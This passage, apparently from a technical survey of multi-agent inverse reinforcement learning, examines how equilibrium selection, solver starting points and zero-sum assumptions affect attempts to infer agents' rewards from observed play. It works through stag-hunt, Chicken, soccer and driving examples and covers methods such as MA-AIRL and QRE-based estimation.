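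The working algorithm avoids the problem by never computing an equilibrium. Song and colleagues drop the entropy term and train the policies against one discriminator per agent. In a task where a speaker guides a listener to a landmark, a version that assumes shared rewards reached expert level with 200 demonstrations, while direct copying did not reach it with 400. In another task, two-legged walkers carrying a plank over rougher ground than in the demonstrations failed 26.2% of the time with this method and 39.8% with direct copying.

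MA-GAIL is less suited to inferring rewards because, once the imitation is perfect, the best discriminator outputs one half for every action, which contains no information about what the experts wanted. MA-AIRL avoids this because its discriminator explicitly includes the sampler's action probabilities, so $f_i$ stays informative even when the output is one half.

Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL and MA-GAIL on the speaker task, on a navigation task in which three agents cover three landmarks, and on Keep-Away, with 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each. In navigation, the average return was −47.5 for MA-AIRL and −52.8 for MA-GAIL, compared with −43.2 for the experts and −391.3 for random play. In the speaker task, both methods came within 0.1 of the experts' −12.7, and the variation between runs was too large to rank them.

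In Keep-Away, MA-AIRL outperformed MA-GAIL in both roles. Against an expert opponent, the agent trying to reach the landmark earned −6.79 when trained with MA-AIRL and −6.98 when trained with MA-GAIL. An expert in that role earned less against an opponent trained with MA-AIRL (−7.37) than against one trained with MA-GAIL (−6.92).

Yu and colleagues tested the rewards by comparing true and inferred returns over whole trajectories. The table gives the published correlations, averaged over agents. Pearson correlation measures how close the relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how well the rankings agree.

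| Task | Pearson, MA-GAIL | Pearson, MA-AIRL | Spearman, MA-GAIL | Spearman, MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.556 | 0.882 | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Speaker and listener | 0.612 | 0.848 | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| Keep-Away | 0.445 | 0.694 | 0.538 | 0.721 |

MA-AIRL did better in every case. During training on the navigation task, MA-GAIL's correlation started high and then fell sharply, as expected from the argument about its discriminators. These results support the discriminator design more than they support LSBRE. The researchers trained the expert policies on the true rewards, using the same algorithm as for the samplers, and did not check whether those policies formed an LSBRE.

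### What later methods keep

Some later work keeps the adversarial training but drops the equilibrium theory. *Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tian, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses one discriminator per agent and independent policies, as before. It adds rotated and reflected copies of the demonstrations so that the method needs fewer original demonstrations. In its theory, the goal is a reward under which the experts' joint policy is optimal. This treats the agents as a team, so there is no equilibrium selection to address.

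However, Tian and colleagues' use of reflected copies assumes that each agent's policy is symmetric, so that a mirrored situation leads to the mirrored action. Robots whose convention is to always pass each other on the right violate this assumption, because their mirror images pass on the left. Adding the reflections to their data would mix two equilibria, although the robots used only one.

Other methods drop LSBRE. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* credits Yu and colleagues with the QRE formula and builds on it without adversarial training. It reports that its method often beats earlier ones by a factor of two to five or more in reward, sample efficiency and reward recovery. Freihaut and Ramponi also assume that the experts play a QRE. *DIML* (2026) cites MA-AIRL as an approach that scales to large problems, but DIML instead infers the shared mechanism that turns everyone's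 actions into payoffs.

Aguirre Salazar and colleagues (2026) stay closest to the original idea. They keep the unique stationary distribution but replace turns with simultaneous replies, and they let each player have its own precision. Their game has only four joint actions, so they can compute the distribution exactly and maximize the full likelihood instead of the pseudolikelihood. But because simultaneous replies lead to independent play, the long-run data contain only two numbers, the frequency of each player's first action. Each player's replies depend on two unknown payoff differences, one for each action of the other player. The data therefore cannot determine all four differences unless the observer restricts the payoffs in advance.

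## Equilibria chosen by a numerical solver

Forward solving runs a program to search for a Nash equilibrium for each reward the observer tries, and the observer compares the result with the data. The equilibrium the program finds often depends on its starting point, and can also depend on the order of its updates and the rule that stops it. In the turn-taking process behind LSBRE, by contrast, the starting point has no effect in the long run.

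### Best replies from a half-and-half start

Iterated best response is one of the simplest solvers. Each hunter starts with a guess about how often the partner plays Stag and chooses the best reply. Each then replies to the partner's new choice, and they repeat this until neither wants to change. If both start with a guess of one half, they expect Stag to earn 2 on average and Hare to earn $h$. The solver therefore stops with both playing Stag if $h$ is below 2, and with both playing Hare if $h$ is above 2.

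The solver therefore returns the risk-dominant equilibrium. Its starting guess of one half leads to this choice, although the program contains no explicit rule favoring risk dominance. As before, an observer who only sees both players choose Stag concludes that hares are worth less than 2, when they are worth 3.

The solver's selection rule depends on the starting guess. If both hunters start by guessing that their partner plays Stag with probability $q_0$, the solver returns both-Stag when $h$ is below $4q_0$ and both-Hare when $h$ is above $4q_0$.

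| Starting guess $q_0$ | Returned at $h = 3$ | $h$ inferred from both-Stag | $h$ inferred from both-Hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both-Hare | Below 1 (false) | Above 1 |
| 0.5 | Both-Hare | Below 2 (false) | Above 2 |
| 0.9 | Both-Stag | Below 3.6 | Above 3.6 (false) |

A starting guess above 3/4 excludes the true value for pairs of hunters who always take hares, and a guess below 3/4 excludes it for pairs who always go after the stag, so no starting guess works for both.

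The order of updates also affects which equilibrium the solver returns. Suppose $h = 3$ and the solver starts with the first hunter at the stag and the second taking hares. If the first hunter updates first, he switches to hares and the solver returns both-Hare. If the second updates first, she switches to the stag and the solver returns both-Stag. If they update at the same time, they swap actions at every step and the solver never converges.

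Many solvers stop once no player can gain more than some small amount by deviating. Suppose that amount is 0.1 and the solver starts with each hunter playing Stag with probability 0.5. For any $h$ between 1.8 and 2.2, the solver would stop before its first update and return those starting strategies.

### A solver for competitive games

Wang and Klabjan (2018), in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, put a solver inside the loop because they did not want to assume that experts play an equilibrium. They consider Markov games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. For a candidate reward, the solver looks for equilibrium policies $f^*$ and $g^*$. If $f^E$ and $g^E$ are the experts' policies and $v$ is the first player's value, the loss is the average over states of

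$$v^{f^*,\,g^E} - v^{f^E,\,g^*}.$$

The first term is what the equilibrium player earns against the second expert, and the second term is what the first expert earns against the equilibrium player. The loss is zero if both experts do as well as equilibrium play would. In practice, the experts choose only the first action of each simulated game, and the rest come from the solver's policies. The program updates the reward only when it estimates that the solver's policies are within a set threshold of equilibrium.

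Wang and Klabjan say that a game having several equilibria causes no extra problems, because all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value. However, the loss also depends on how much an equilibrium policy earns against an expert who makes mistakes, and this can differ between equilibria. Suppose two equilibrium policies both earn 0 against perfect play, but one earns 1 and the other 5 when the opponent makes a certain mistake. An expert who makes that mistake one time in ten adds 0.1 to the loss if the solver returns the first policy and 0.5 if it returns the second.

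Wang and Klabjan tested their method on a game with 390,625 states, in which two predators chase two prey on a five-by-five grid. The inferred rewards had a correlation of 0.65 to 0.68 with the true rewards, compared with at most 0.28 for two older methods, which they had to adapt to a game of this size. Against equilibrium opponents, the learned predators did 10 to 13% worse than equilibrium predators, and the learned prey did 4 to 9% worse than equilibrium prey.

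The demonstrations came from Wang and Klabjan's own solver, with each animal departing from its chosen move 5, 10 or 20% of the time. The test therefore shows that the method can work despite random mistakes, but not what happens when experts follow an equilibrium that the solver would not find. The method also needed outside information about the reward, because a reward of zero makes the loss zero. Wang and Klabjan therefore assumed that the predators' reward tends to fall as their average distance from the prey grows. They argue that this assumption alone did not produce the result, because policies from early in training behaved quite differently from the final ones.

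### Gradients that follow one equilibrium

With iterated best response, a small change in $h$ changes nothing unless it crosses the threshold, so the observer gets no hint about which way to move. Equilibria that vary smoothly with the reward do give such a hint. Suppose an equilibrium $x$ under reward parameters $\theta$ satisfies a system of equations $F(x,\theta) = 0$. The implicit function theorem then gives

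$$\frac{dx}{d\theta} = -\Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta},$$

provided that the inverse exists. The observer can use this to find which change in the reward would bring the predicted equilibrium closer to the data, without having to differentiate every step the solver took.

The formula describes how one equilibrium moves and contains no information about the others. *Learning Rationality in Potential Games* (2023) applies it with a fixed list of the constraints that bind at the equilibrium. *Learning Game-Theoretic Models of Multiagent Trajectories Using Implicit Layers* (2020) divides the players' joint actions into regions that each contain one local equilibrium and differentiates each equilibrium separately.

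The noisy hunters show where this can go wrong. In a QRE where both play Stag with probability $p$, the formula gives

$$\frac{dp}{dh} = -\frac{\lambda\,p(1-p)}{1-4\lambda\,p(1-p)}.$$

At $\lambda = 5$, the QRE near both-Stag exists only while $h$ is below about 3.21. At that value, $p$ has fallen to 0.95, the denominator reaches zero, and the equilibrium disappears. The QRE near both-Hare exists only while $h$ is above about 0.79. Between these values of $h$, the game has both.

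Suppose the data come from the pair near both-Stag, who hunt stag on 99.2% of days, and the solver restarts from half-and-half for every candidate $h$. Just below $h = 2$, the solver predicts slightly too much stag hunting, so following the gradient raises $h$ toward its true value of 3. But just above 2, the solver switches to the other equilibrium and predicts almost no stag hunting. The squared error jumps from nearly 0 to about 0.98, and the observer cannot predict this jump from the gradient.

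To save time, many programs start each search from the previous solution. The result then depends on the order in which the observer tries the rewards. If the observer starts at $h = 0.5$ and increases $h$, the solver stays near both-Stag and the fit is best at the true value of 3. If the observer starts at $h = 3.5$ and decreases $h$, the solver starts near both-Hare and stays there until $h$ falls below 0.79. In this case, the fit at the true value is very poor and the gradient there is almost zero.

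Equilibria can also disappear without such a warning in the slope. *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2014) proves that equilibria meeting a non-degeneracy condition survive small smooth changes in the players' costs. In its example of equilibria that do not survive, two players each choose a number and want to match the other, so every matching pair is an equilibrium. If one player instead wants to be slightly below the other, no equilibrium is left, however small the desired gap.

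### Trajectory games in robotics

Roboticists study inverse dynamic games, in which players control continuous motions and an observer infers the weights they put on goals such as speed, comfort and distance from others. Finding a full Nash equilibrium is usually too hard, so most methods compute a local one, in which no player can gain from a small change to their own plan. When two cars approach a junction, either car going first can be a local equilibrium, because reversing the order would take a large change by both drivers.

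Some of these papers state their solution concept carefully. *Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Inga, Bischoff and colleagues, 2019) gives separate methods for players who cooperate efficiently, Nash players who commit to a plan in advance, and Nash players who react to the state as it changes. But choosing one of these concepts does not determine who goes first at the junction.

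In *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a game to recordings of traffic in Washington, D.C. They estimated ten parameters, including desired speed and reaction delay, for each of 819 vehicles. The program changes one driver's parameters, solves the whole game again and keeps the change if the simulated positions move closer to the recorded ones. The calibrated game reproduced the positions with an average error of 1.00 metre.

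Unusually, they explain what selects the equilibrium. A game may have several equilibria, with different passing orders, and which one the solver finds depends on the parameters and on its starting trajectories. In those trajectories, each driver heads for the destination at the candidate desired speed and ignores everyone else. Desired speed therefore affects both the driver's objective and the solver's starting point. Suppose a driver goes first only because the other yields out of courtesy. The solver might reproduce that order only if the first driver's desired speed is high enough to put that car ahead in the starting trajectories. The calibration would then wrongly attribute the order to the first driver's preference for speed.

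The data do not always correct such an error. When Khakpour and colleagues varied the parameters one at a time for 120 drivers, the recordings did not determine desired speed for 37% of them, because the known end point already fixed the time of arrival. Yet desired speed had by far the largest effect on predictions when the end point was unknown. They also checked their solutions by holding the other drivers' plans fixed and looking for a better plan for each driver. Such a check can confirm that a solution is close to an equilibrium, but not that the drivers were in that equilibrium.

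Other methods avoid solving the game from scratch for each candidate. According to *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* (2024), early ones looked for the parameters under which the recorded motion came closest to satisfying the first-order conditions for an equilibrium. This is conditional inversion for continuous motion, and it requires a complete record of everyone's states and actions. Later methods look for the parameters that make incomplete or noisy observations most probable, with the equilibrium conditions as constraints. *Learning to Play Trajectory Games Against Opponents with Unknown Objectives* (2022) solves a game inside this estimation problem, and *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (2023) uses gradients to do the same for players who react to the state.

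A solver's first-order conditions can determine which equilibrium it finds. *Aerial GRIPPER* (2026), which estimates an opponent's objective during a pursuit, looks for strategies at which the derivative of each player's cost with respect to that player's own strategy is zero. This condition makes gradients convenient to compute and can work well when the best strategies lie strictly inside the permitted range. The derivative of a hunter's payoff with respect to their own probability of Stag is $4q - h$. At $h = 3$ this is zero only when the partner plays Stag with probability 3/4, so a solver that used this condition alone would find the fragile mixed equilibrium and miss the two pure ones. Adding the constraint that probabilities stay between 0 and 1 makes the pure equilibria solutions too.

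Agents may also be wrong about one another's objectives, and *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) tries to infer what each agent believes the others' objectives are. Each agent may then be planning for a different game, so the observer needs an equilibrium for each game.

### Inference without an inner solver

Goktas and colleagues don't use a solver when they observe the equilibrium itself. They minimize its exploitability with two opposing searches. One adjusts the payoff parameters to lower the exploitability, while the other looks for deviations that raise it.

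The method requires the observer to be able to compute every player's payoff and its gradient for any strategies and parameters. In Markov games, the observer instead needs a differentiable simulator that returns rewards and transition probabilities along with their gradients. In effect, the observer knows the formula for the payoffs and lacks only the values of some of its parameters.

In return, Goktas and colleagues guarantee that the algorithm finds parameters under which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating from the observed strategies. In a one-shot game this takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps if the payoffs are smooth, each player's payoff is concave in their own strategy, and each player's regret is convex in the parameters. The guarantee holds however many other equilibria the game has, but it doesn't ensure that the algorithm finds the true parameters.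 For that, no two sets of parameters could share an equilibrium, and Goktas and colleagues note that this condition fails even in games with a unique equilibrium. If both hunters always play Stag, any $h$ up to 4 satisfies the guarantee. The search's starting point can therefore still influence the inferred reward, although it no longer selects an equilibrium.

Goktas and colleagues give a weaker guarantee, of only a local solution, when the observer has only samples of play. The algorithm must then find the strategies as well as the parameters, and it minimizes a weighted sum of the mismatch with the data and the players' regret. Suppose the hunters always play both-Stag, but the search starts at both-Hare with $h = 3$ and gives the two terms equal weight. Changing both strategies to play Stag with a small probability $p$ lowers the expected number of mismatched actions by $2p$ but raises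 total regret by about $6p$. The sum rises, so the search stays at both-Hare, an equilibrium that matches none of the data.

### Looking for the equilibrium people are playing

One remedy is to run the solver from many starting points. For $h = 3$, if the hunters update in turn from random strategies, about a quarter of the starts lead to both-Stag and the rest to both-Hare. With ten starts, the solver would miss both-Stag about 6% of the time. It would almost certainly miss the mixed equilibrium however many starts it used.

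How well this works depends on the game. *An α-potential linear approximation for LQ differential games* (2026) compares combinations of solver and starting point on games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Any two combinations reached the same equilibrium in at least 98.4% of cases, and the paper concludes that changing the starting point or the solver is of little use for exploring other equilibria. This agreement makes the results easier to reproduce, but it does not show that people would choose the same equilibrium. When $h = 3$, for example, the solver reaches both-Hare from starting guesses of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, whatever the hunters actually do.

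If the solver does find several equilibria, the observer can score each candidate reward by the equilibrium nearest the data. When both hunters choose Stag, this method accepts every $h$ up to 4, so it no longer excludes the true value. However, a reward that allows the observed behaviour gets a perfect score even if it also allows other equilibria. For example, $h = 3$ and $h = -1$ both get perfect scores, although both-Stag is one of three equilibria at $h = 3$ and the only one at $h = -1$.

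The observer can fit the motion and the objectives together to get a similar effect without listing equilibria. *Inferring Objectives in Continuous Dynamic Games from Noise-Corrupted Partial State Observations* (2021) fits both without repeatedly solving the game, and returns a game solution with the estimated objectives. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) gives its solver the expert's trajectory as an input, which can also keep the solution near the data. Such a solution may not be the one the same agents would reach from a new starting position.

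*Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) treats the equilibrium as something a robot infers while it moves among people. The solver is deterministic, so each set of starting strategies leads to one equilibrium and can represent it. The robot samples many sets of starting strategies, solves the game from each one and uses the solutions to predict everyone's next positions. After seeing where people went, it gives more weight to the equilibria whose predictions were more accurate, merges duplicates and follows its own strategy in the most probable one.

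In simulations with two players crossing paths, the solver found two kinds of equilibrium, one for each order of passing. With three players it found eight, one for each of the six orders of passing and two in which everyone circled the middle, clockwise or anticlockwise. Across 100 three-player simulations, a robot that inferred the equilibrium lowered the costs of all the players compared with one that picked an equilibrium at random. Updating one equilibrium took just under 2 milliseconds with three players and 131 milliseconds with five. With five players, a planning step that updated all 150 samples took 19.7 seconds, but the average step took 3.2 seconds because many samples merged or dropped out.

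Peters and colleagues note that the robot cannot infer an equilibrium that none of its starting strategies reaches. The simulated people also followed equilibria from the same kind of solver, and the method assumes that they had already agreed on one equilibrium among themselves. Real pedestrians might not follow such equilibria or agree on one beforehand.

The robot also knew everyone's costs. Peters and colleagues suggest inferring unknown objectives in the same way, but that would be harder. An observer who knows that $h = 3$ and that a pair plays one of the two pure equilibria can tell which one after a single day. If $h$ were unknown, the observer could not determine its exact value after any number of days.

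## Two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single table of payoffs describes what both players want. Such a game can have many equilibria, but a given player's payoff is the same in all of them. An observer who uses a solver to predict the players' payoffs therefore gets the same answer whichever equilibrium the solver returns.

### The same value in every equilibrium

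Let $A$ be the table of the row player's payoffs, so that the column player gets $-A$. If the row player chooses rows with probabilities $p$ and the column player chooses columns with probabilities $q$, the row player earns $p^\top A q$ on average. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that

$$\max_p \min_q\, p^\top A q \;=\; \min_q \max_p\, p^\top A q \;=\; v.$$

The row player has a strategy that earns at least $v$ whatever the column player does, and the column player has one that never lets the row player earn more than $v$. Game theorists call $v$ the value of the game.

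All equilibria have this value. Suppose $(p,q)$ and $(p',q')$ are both equilibria. In the first, the row player cannot gain by switching to $p'$, so $p^\top A q \ge p'^\top A q$. In the second, the column player cannot gain by switching to $q$, so $p'^\top A q \ge p'^\top A q'$. The row player therefore gets at least as much in the first equilibrium as in the second. Swapping the two equilibria in this argument gives the reverse inequality, so their values are equal.

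The players can also swap strategies between equilibria. Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, use a form of the theorem that makes this easy to see. A pair $(p,q)$ is an equilibrium with value $v$ exactly when

$$(A^\top p)_j \ge v \;\text{ for every column } j, \qquad (Aq)_i \le v \;\text{ for every row } i.$$

The first condition involves only the row player's strategy and the second only the column player's, so any row strategy from one equilibrium forms an equilibrium with any column strategy from another. The hunters' game lacks this property, and its equilibria also differ in value (4 and 3). If one hunter follows the both-Stag equilibrium while the other follows both-Hare, the one hunting stag waits alone.

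Shapley extended the theorem to Markov games in 1953. Each state has a value, which is the value of a one-step game whose payoffs include the discounted value of the states that follow.

An observer who knows the rewards can therefore say what the players obtain without a rule for selecting an equilibrium. However, the players' actions do not reveal the game's value, because adding a constant to every payoff changes nobody's behaviour.

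### What different equilibria reveal

Equilibria with the same value can still differ in what they teach an observer. Suppose the row player's payoffs are as follows.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | −1 |

Top forms an equilibrium with Left, Right or any mixture of the two, and the value is always 0. Bottom is not part of any equilibrium, because the column player would respond to it with Right.

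Suppose an observer knows the top row of the table but not the bottom row. If the players choose Top and Left, the observer learns that the bottom-left payoff is at most 0, because otherwise the row player would switch to Bottom. The bottom-right payoff could be anything. If they choose Top and Right, the observer learns that the bottom-right payoff is at most 0 and learns nothing about the bottom-left one. If the column player chooses each column half the time, the observer learns only that the two payoffs average at most 0.

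The payoff that the data leave undetermined can cause harm later. After seeing only Top and Left, the observer might infer a bottom row of 0 and 5. Bottom would then look at least as good as Top against either column. A player who trusted these payoffs and chose Bottom would lose 1, because a real opponent would choose Right. All equilibria of one game have the same value, but this guarantee does not extend across the different games that fit the data.

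Forward solving can also reject the true payoff if it compares predicted actions with demonstrated ones. Suppose the only unknown is the top-right payoff, whose true value is 0, and the solver returns Left whenever the column player is indifferent. The demonstrators always choose Top and Right, but the solver predicts Left at the true payoff. Its prediction is perfect at any payoff between −1 and 0, because the column player then strictly prefers Right. The observer therefore rejects the true value and finds that −0.9 fits as well as −0.01. Comparing earnings avoids this, since the demonstrated play and the solver's play both earn 0 at the true payoff.

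### A Bayesian method and a game of soccer

Lin, Beling and Cogill assume that the observer knows both players' complete policies. Like the later method for general-sum games, theirs picks the most probable reward that makes the observed policies an equilibrium. For a bell-shaped prior over the row player's rewards $r$, with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, this is a quadratic program:

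$$\min_r\; \tfrac12\,(r-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(r-\mu) \quad\text{subject to the minimax conditions in every state.}$$

To define the probability of the observed policies, they first assume that when a reward allows several equilibria, the players pick one uniformly at random. This selection rule would lower the likelihood of rewards with many equilibria. They then drop the rule by assuming that every reward of interest has only one equilibrium.

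The program's estimated reward often violates the assumption of a unique equilibrium. If a zero-sum game has a single equilibrium, every action a player leaves unused is strictly worse than the ones it uses. Suppose the observed strategies are pure and the prior mean makes some unused action look better than the observed one. The program moves the reward only as far from the prior mean as necessary, which leaves some unused action exactly as good as the observed one, so the estimated game has several equilibria. The estimate is still useful as the reward closest to the prior mean that makes the observed play an equilibrium, and finding it requires no selection rule.

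They tested the method on a simplified soccer game with 800 states. Two players move on a grid of four rows and five columns, and whoever has the ball can carry it into the opponent's goal or shoot from any square, with a chance of scoring that depends on the square. If the players land on the same square, the ball changes hands with a fixed probability, which was 0.6 in the demonstrations. The observer had to infer where the goals were and how likely a shot from each square was to succeed.

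The researchers tried three prior means and two covariance matrices. One matrix treated all rewards as independent, and the other encoded some knowledge of the game, such as that a shot's chance of success depends only on the shooter's position. They then gave the learned rewards to a new player, who used them to compute an equilibrium strategy and played against one of the original players. The results below are from matches in which the ball changed hands with probability 0.4, and the winning percentages exclude games without a winner.

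| Prior mean | Error in shot success, independent | Error in shot success, structured | Newcomer's wins, independent | Newcomer's wins, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards having the ball | 0.454 | 0.067 | 0% | 49.6% |
| Guesses that the goals are somewhere at the ends | 0.217 | 0.039 | 37.6% | 49.7% |
| Knows the goal squares | 0.206 | 0.026 | 37.6% | 49.2% |

A newcomer with the true rewards won 49.95% of games, and one who moved at random won 22.8%. The structured prior was therefore enough for nearly perfect play, even when its mean was poor. With the weakest prior, the newcomer did worse than random, presumably because the learned rewards favored keeping the ball over scoring.

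The matches also show a practical benefit of the minimax facts. Unlike a hunter who meets a new partner, the newcomer had a strategy that guarantees the value of the game against every equilibrium strategy, so it did not have to guess which one the opponent would use.

Actions that the players avoid remain hard to learn about. When the ball was less likely to change hands, the players preferred to dribble and stopped shooting from poor positions, so the estimates of shot success became less accurate.

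The assumption of complete knowledge is demanding. Lin, Beling and Cogill point out that an observer cannot determine a mixed strategy exactly from a finite number of actions. A related paper, *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (2014), states explicitly that each player also knows the other's rewards perfectly. The later paper *Bayesian Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Policy Recommendation* considers an observer who sees only actions and state transitions.

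### Learning payoffs through a noisy solver

A two-player zero-sum game has only one QRE, as Leonardos and colleagues proved for a wider class of games. It solves

$$\max_p \min_q\; p^\top A q + \tau H(p) - \tau H(q),$$

where $H$ is entropy and $\tau$ the temperature.

Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, rely on the QRE being unique when they compute the equilibrium from the payoffs. They chose QRE because Nash equilibria may not be unique, can jump when the payoffs change slightly, and often leave some actions unplayed. They fix the precision at 1, compute the QRE with Newton's method and differentiate the solution to see how each payoff affects the fit. The QRE also varies smoothly with the payoffs, so the search avoids the sudden jumps that misled the observer of the noisy hunters.

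Ling and colleagues' method also handles games with several moves and hidden information. Listing every complete plan for such a game is impractical. In one-card poker with 13 cards, for example, each player has about 67 million. The method instead describes a strategy by the probabilities of a player's sequences of moves, which takes 52 numbers in the poker example, and adds an entropy term at each decision. Ling and colleagues prove that the solution is equivalent to the QRE of the game with every plan listed.

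In a four-card version of the game, the method inferred how players believed the deck was stacked. In a security game, a defender split five analysts between two targets, and each analyst had a 50% chance of stopping an attack. The method recovered how much the targets were worth to the attacker from the defender's actions alone. This is possible only because the method assumes that the attacker's gain is the defender's loss.

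In a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose stakes depended on observable features, increasing the data from 2,000 to 5,000 observations made the predicted strategies much more accurate but did not improve the inferred payoff parameters. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that many payoff tables can produce the same quantal response equilibrium.

### When one noisy equilibrium identifies the payoffs

Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, work out when only one payoff table is possible. They assume that the observer knows the precision and that each payoff is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, with unknown weights $\theta$. Taking the first row and the first column as baselines, the logit rule gives

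$$\sum_b q(b)\,\big[A(a,b)-A(1,b)\big] = \tau\ln\frac{p(a)}{p(1)}, \qquad \sum_a p(a)\,\big[A(a,b)-A(a,1)\big] = -\tau\ln\frac{q(b)}{q(1)}.$$

With $m$ rows and $n$ columns, there are $m+n-2$ such equations, all linear in $\theta$. The weights are unique exactly when the coefficient matrix has rank $d$, which means that any change in the weights violates at least one equation. Both players' choices help determine the same payoff table, whereas in a general-sum game each player's choices would provide information only about that player's own payoffs.

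In the two-row game, the top row's payoffs are known, which leaves two equations for the two unknown payoffs in the bottom row. At $\lambda = 1$, the row player chooses Top 64% of the time and the column player chooses Right 59% of the time. With these frequencies, the only solution is a bottom row of 0 and −1. A single noisy equilibrium therefore determines the bottom row's payoffs, which neither Top-Left nor Top-Right could determine under exact play.

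This advantage shrinks as the players become more precise. At $\lambda = 10$, the row player chooses Bottom only about once in 170 plays. The true difference between the two bottom payoffs is 1. With 1,000 observations, the standard error of the estimated difference is about 0.2 at $\lambda = 1$ but more than 1 at $\lambda = 10$.

The unique QRE also selects an equilibrium. As $\lambda$ grows, it approaches Top with an even mixture of Left and Right. Suppose the column player habitually chooses Right 99% of the time, which does not lower its payoff against a row player who sticks to Top. An observer who assumes a QRE with $\lambda = 10$ would conclude that Right earns the column player 0.46 more than Left.

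If the rank condition fails, Liao and colleagues estimate the whole set of weights that fit, up to a maximum size. They count how often the players choose each action, insert these frequencies into the equations and keep all weights whose total squared error is below a threshold. With a suitable threshold, the estimated set contains every feasible $\theta$ with high probability. After $N$ observations, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its distance from the true set is at most of order

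$$\sqrt{\frac{m^2+n^2+(m+n)\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The distance here is the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point in either set lies from the other set. The bound omits constants that grow when some actions are rare.

In Markov games, they apply the same equations to the long-run payoffs of each step, then subtract the discounted value of the next step to get the immediate reward. The estimated reward set again approaches the true one at a rate of about $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of recorded games. The first version counts actions separately in each state, so the players must visit every state often enough. A second version removes this requirement by fitting a formula for the policies across states, but it guarantees accuracy only on average over the states the players visit.

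Liao and colleagues claim that a step's reward is unique exactly when the rank condition holds at that step and all later ones. This requirement is stronger than necessary, because their formula for the reward uses the long-run payoffs of only that step and the next. Whether the condition holds depends heavily on the choice of features. If some combination of features adds the same amount to every action's payoff in a state, behaviour does not determine its weight and the condition fails.

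In a one-shot test with four rows, six columns and two features, the errors in the weights and payoffs fell at close to the predicted rate as the sample grew from 1,000 to a million. In another test, with six features and weights that were not unique, the predicted behaviour approached the true behaviour even though the inferred payoffs did not approach the true ones. The Markov test had four states and six steps.

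| Recorded games | Error in rewards | Error in predicted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

Ten times as much data cut the error in behaviour by a factor of 2.9, close to the 3.2 expected from the rate, but cut the error in rewards by a factor of only 1.7. This is consistent with the guarantee, because the estimated set of rewards can approach the true set while the reward the algorithm picks from it stays far from the true reward. In all these tests, the demonstrators played an exact QRE of a zero-sum game, and the algorithm was given its precision.

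### Games that only look zero-sum

Liao and colleagues suggest applications to competing firms and freight carriers, but two firms can both profit from high prices, so their game need not be zero-sum. Even a small departure from zero-sum payoffs can matter. In Chicken, the drivers' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome except a crash, yet the first driver gets −1 in one equilibrium and 1 in another. Neither equilibrium includes a crash, so an observer who saw the drivers' payoffs every day would find that they always added up to zero.

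Suppose this observer knows the first driver's payoffs and sees the first driver always swerve and the second always go straight. Under the zero-sum assumption, the first driver's loss of 10 in a crash becomes a gain of 10 for the second driver. The observed behaviour fits these payoffs, and the observer predicts that the second driver would welcome a crash.

The hunters show a different failure. If an observer who knows none of their payoffs sees daily both-Stag play and assumes a zero-sum game, the partner must be keeping the hunter's payoff as low as possible. The observer concludes that the hunter would do at least as well if the partner left to chase a hare, which is the opposite of the truth. Now suppose the observer sees one pair at both-Stag and another at both-Hare, and assumes they have the same payoffs. The four equilibrium conditions then become

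$$A_{SS} \le A_{SH} \le A_{HH} \le A_{HS} \le A_{SS},$$

where the first letter is the hunter's action and the second is the partner's. All four payoffs must be equal, so the observer infers that the hunters do not care what happens.

For general-sum games, Lin, Beling and Cogill mention that a selection rule could draw an equilibrium uniformly at random or prefer equilibria with higher values. No such rule is necessary to determine what the players receive at the adversarial equilibria in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-sum Stochastic Games*. One can still be necessary when play is noisy, since the hunters can have three quantal response equilibria.

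### Three or more players

In a three-player game, payoffs can add up to zero without every pair of players being opponents. Suppose a landowner makes no choices and loses whatever the two hunters gain. The three payoffs always add up to zero, but both-Stag, worth 4 to each hunter, and both-Hare, worth 3 to each, are still equilibria. Any two-player game can be made into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a passive player whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. Two teams with opposed interests still count as two players if a single controller directs each team.

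With three players, the benefit can disappear even if every pair of players has opposed interests. Suppose one player must give a coin to one of the other two. Every transfer is zero-sum between giver and receiver, and the giver loses one coin either way, so both choices are equilibria. But each receiver gets a coin in only one of them, so the observer needs to know which equilibrium the players are in to tell what each receiver gets.

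This is one of the network games for which Leonardos and colleagues proved that the QRE is unique. In that QRE, the giver chooses each receiver half the time. An observer who assumed the players were at the QRE and saw the giver always choose the same person would infer a preference, although the giver might only be following a habit.

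## Mean-field equilibrium in large populations

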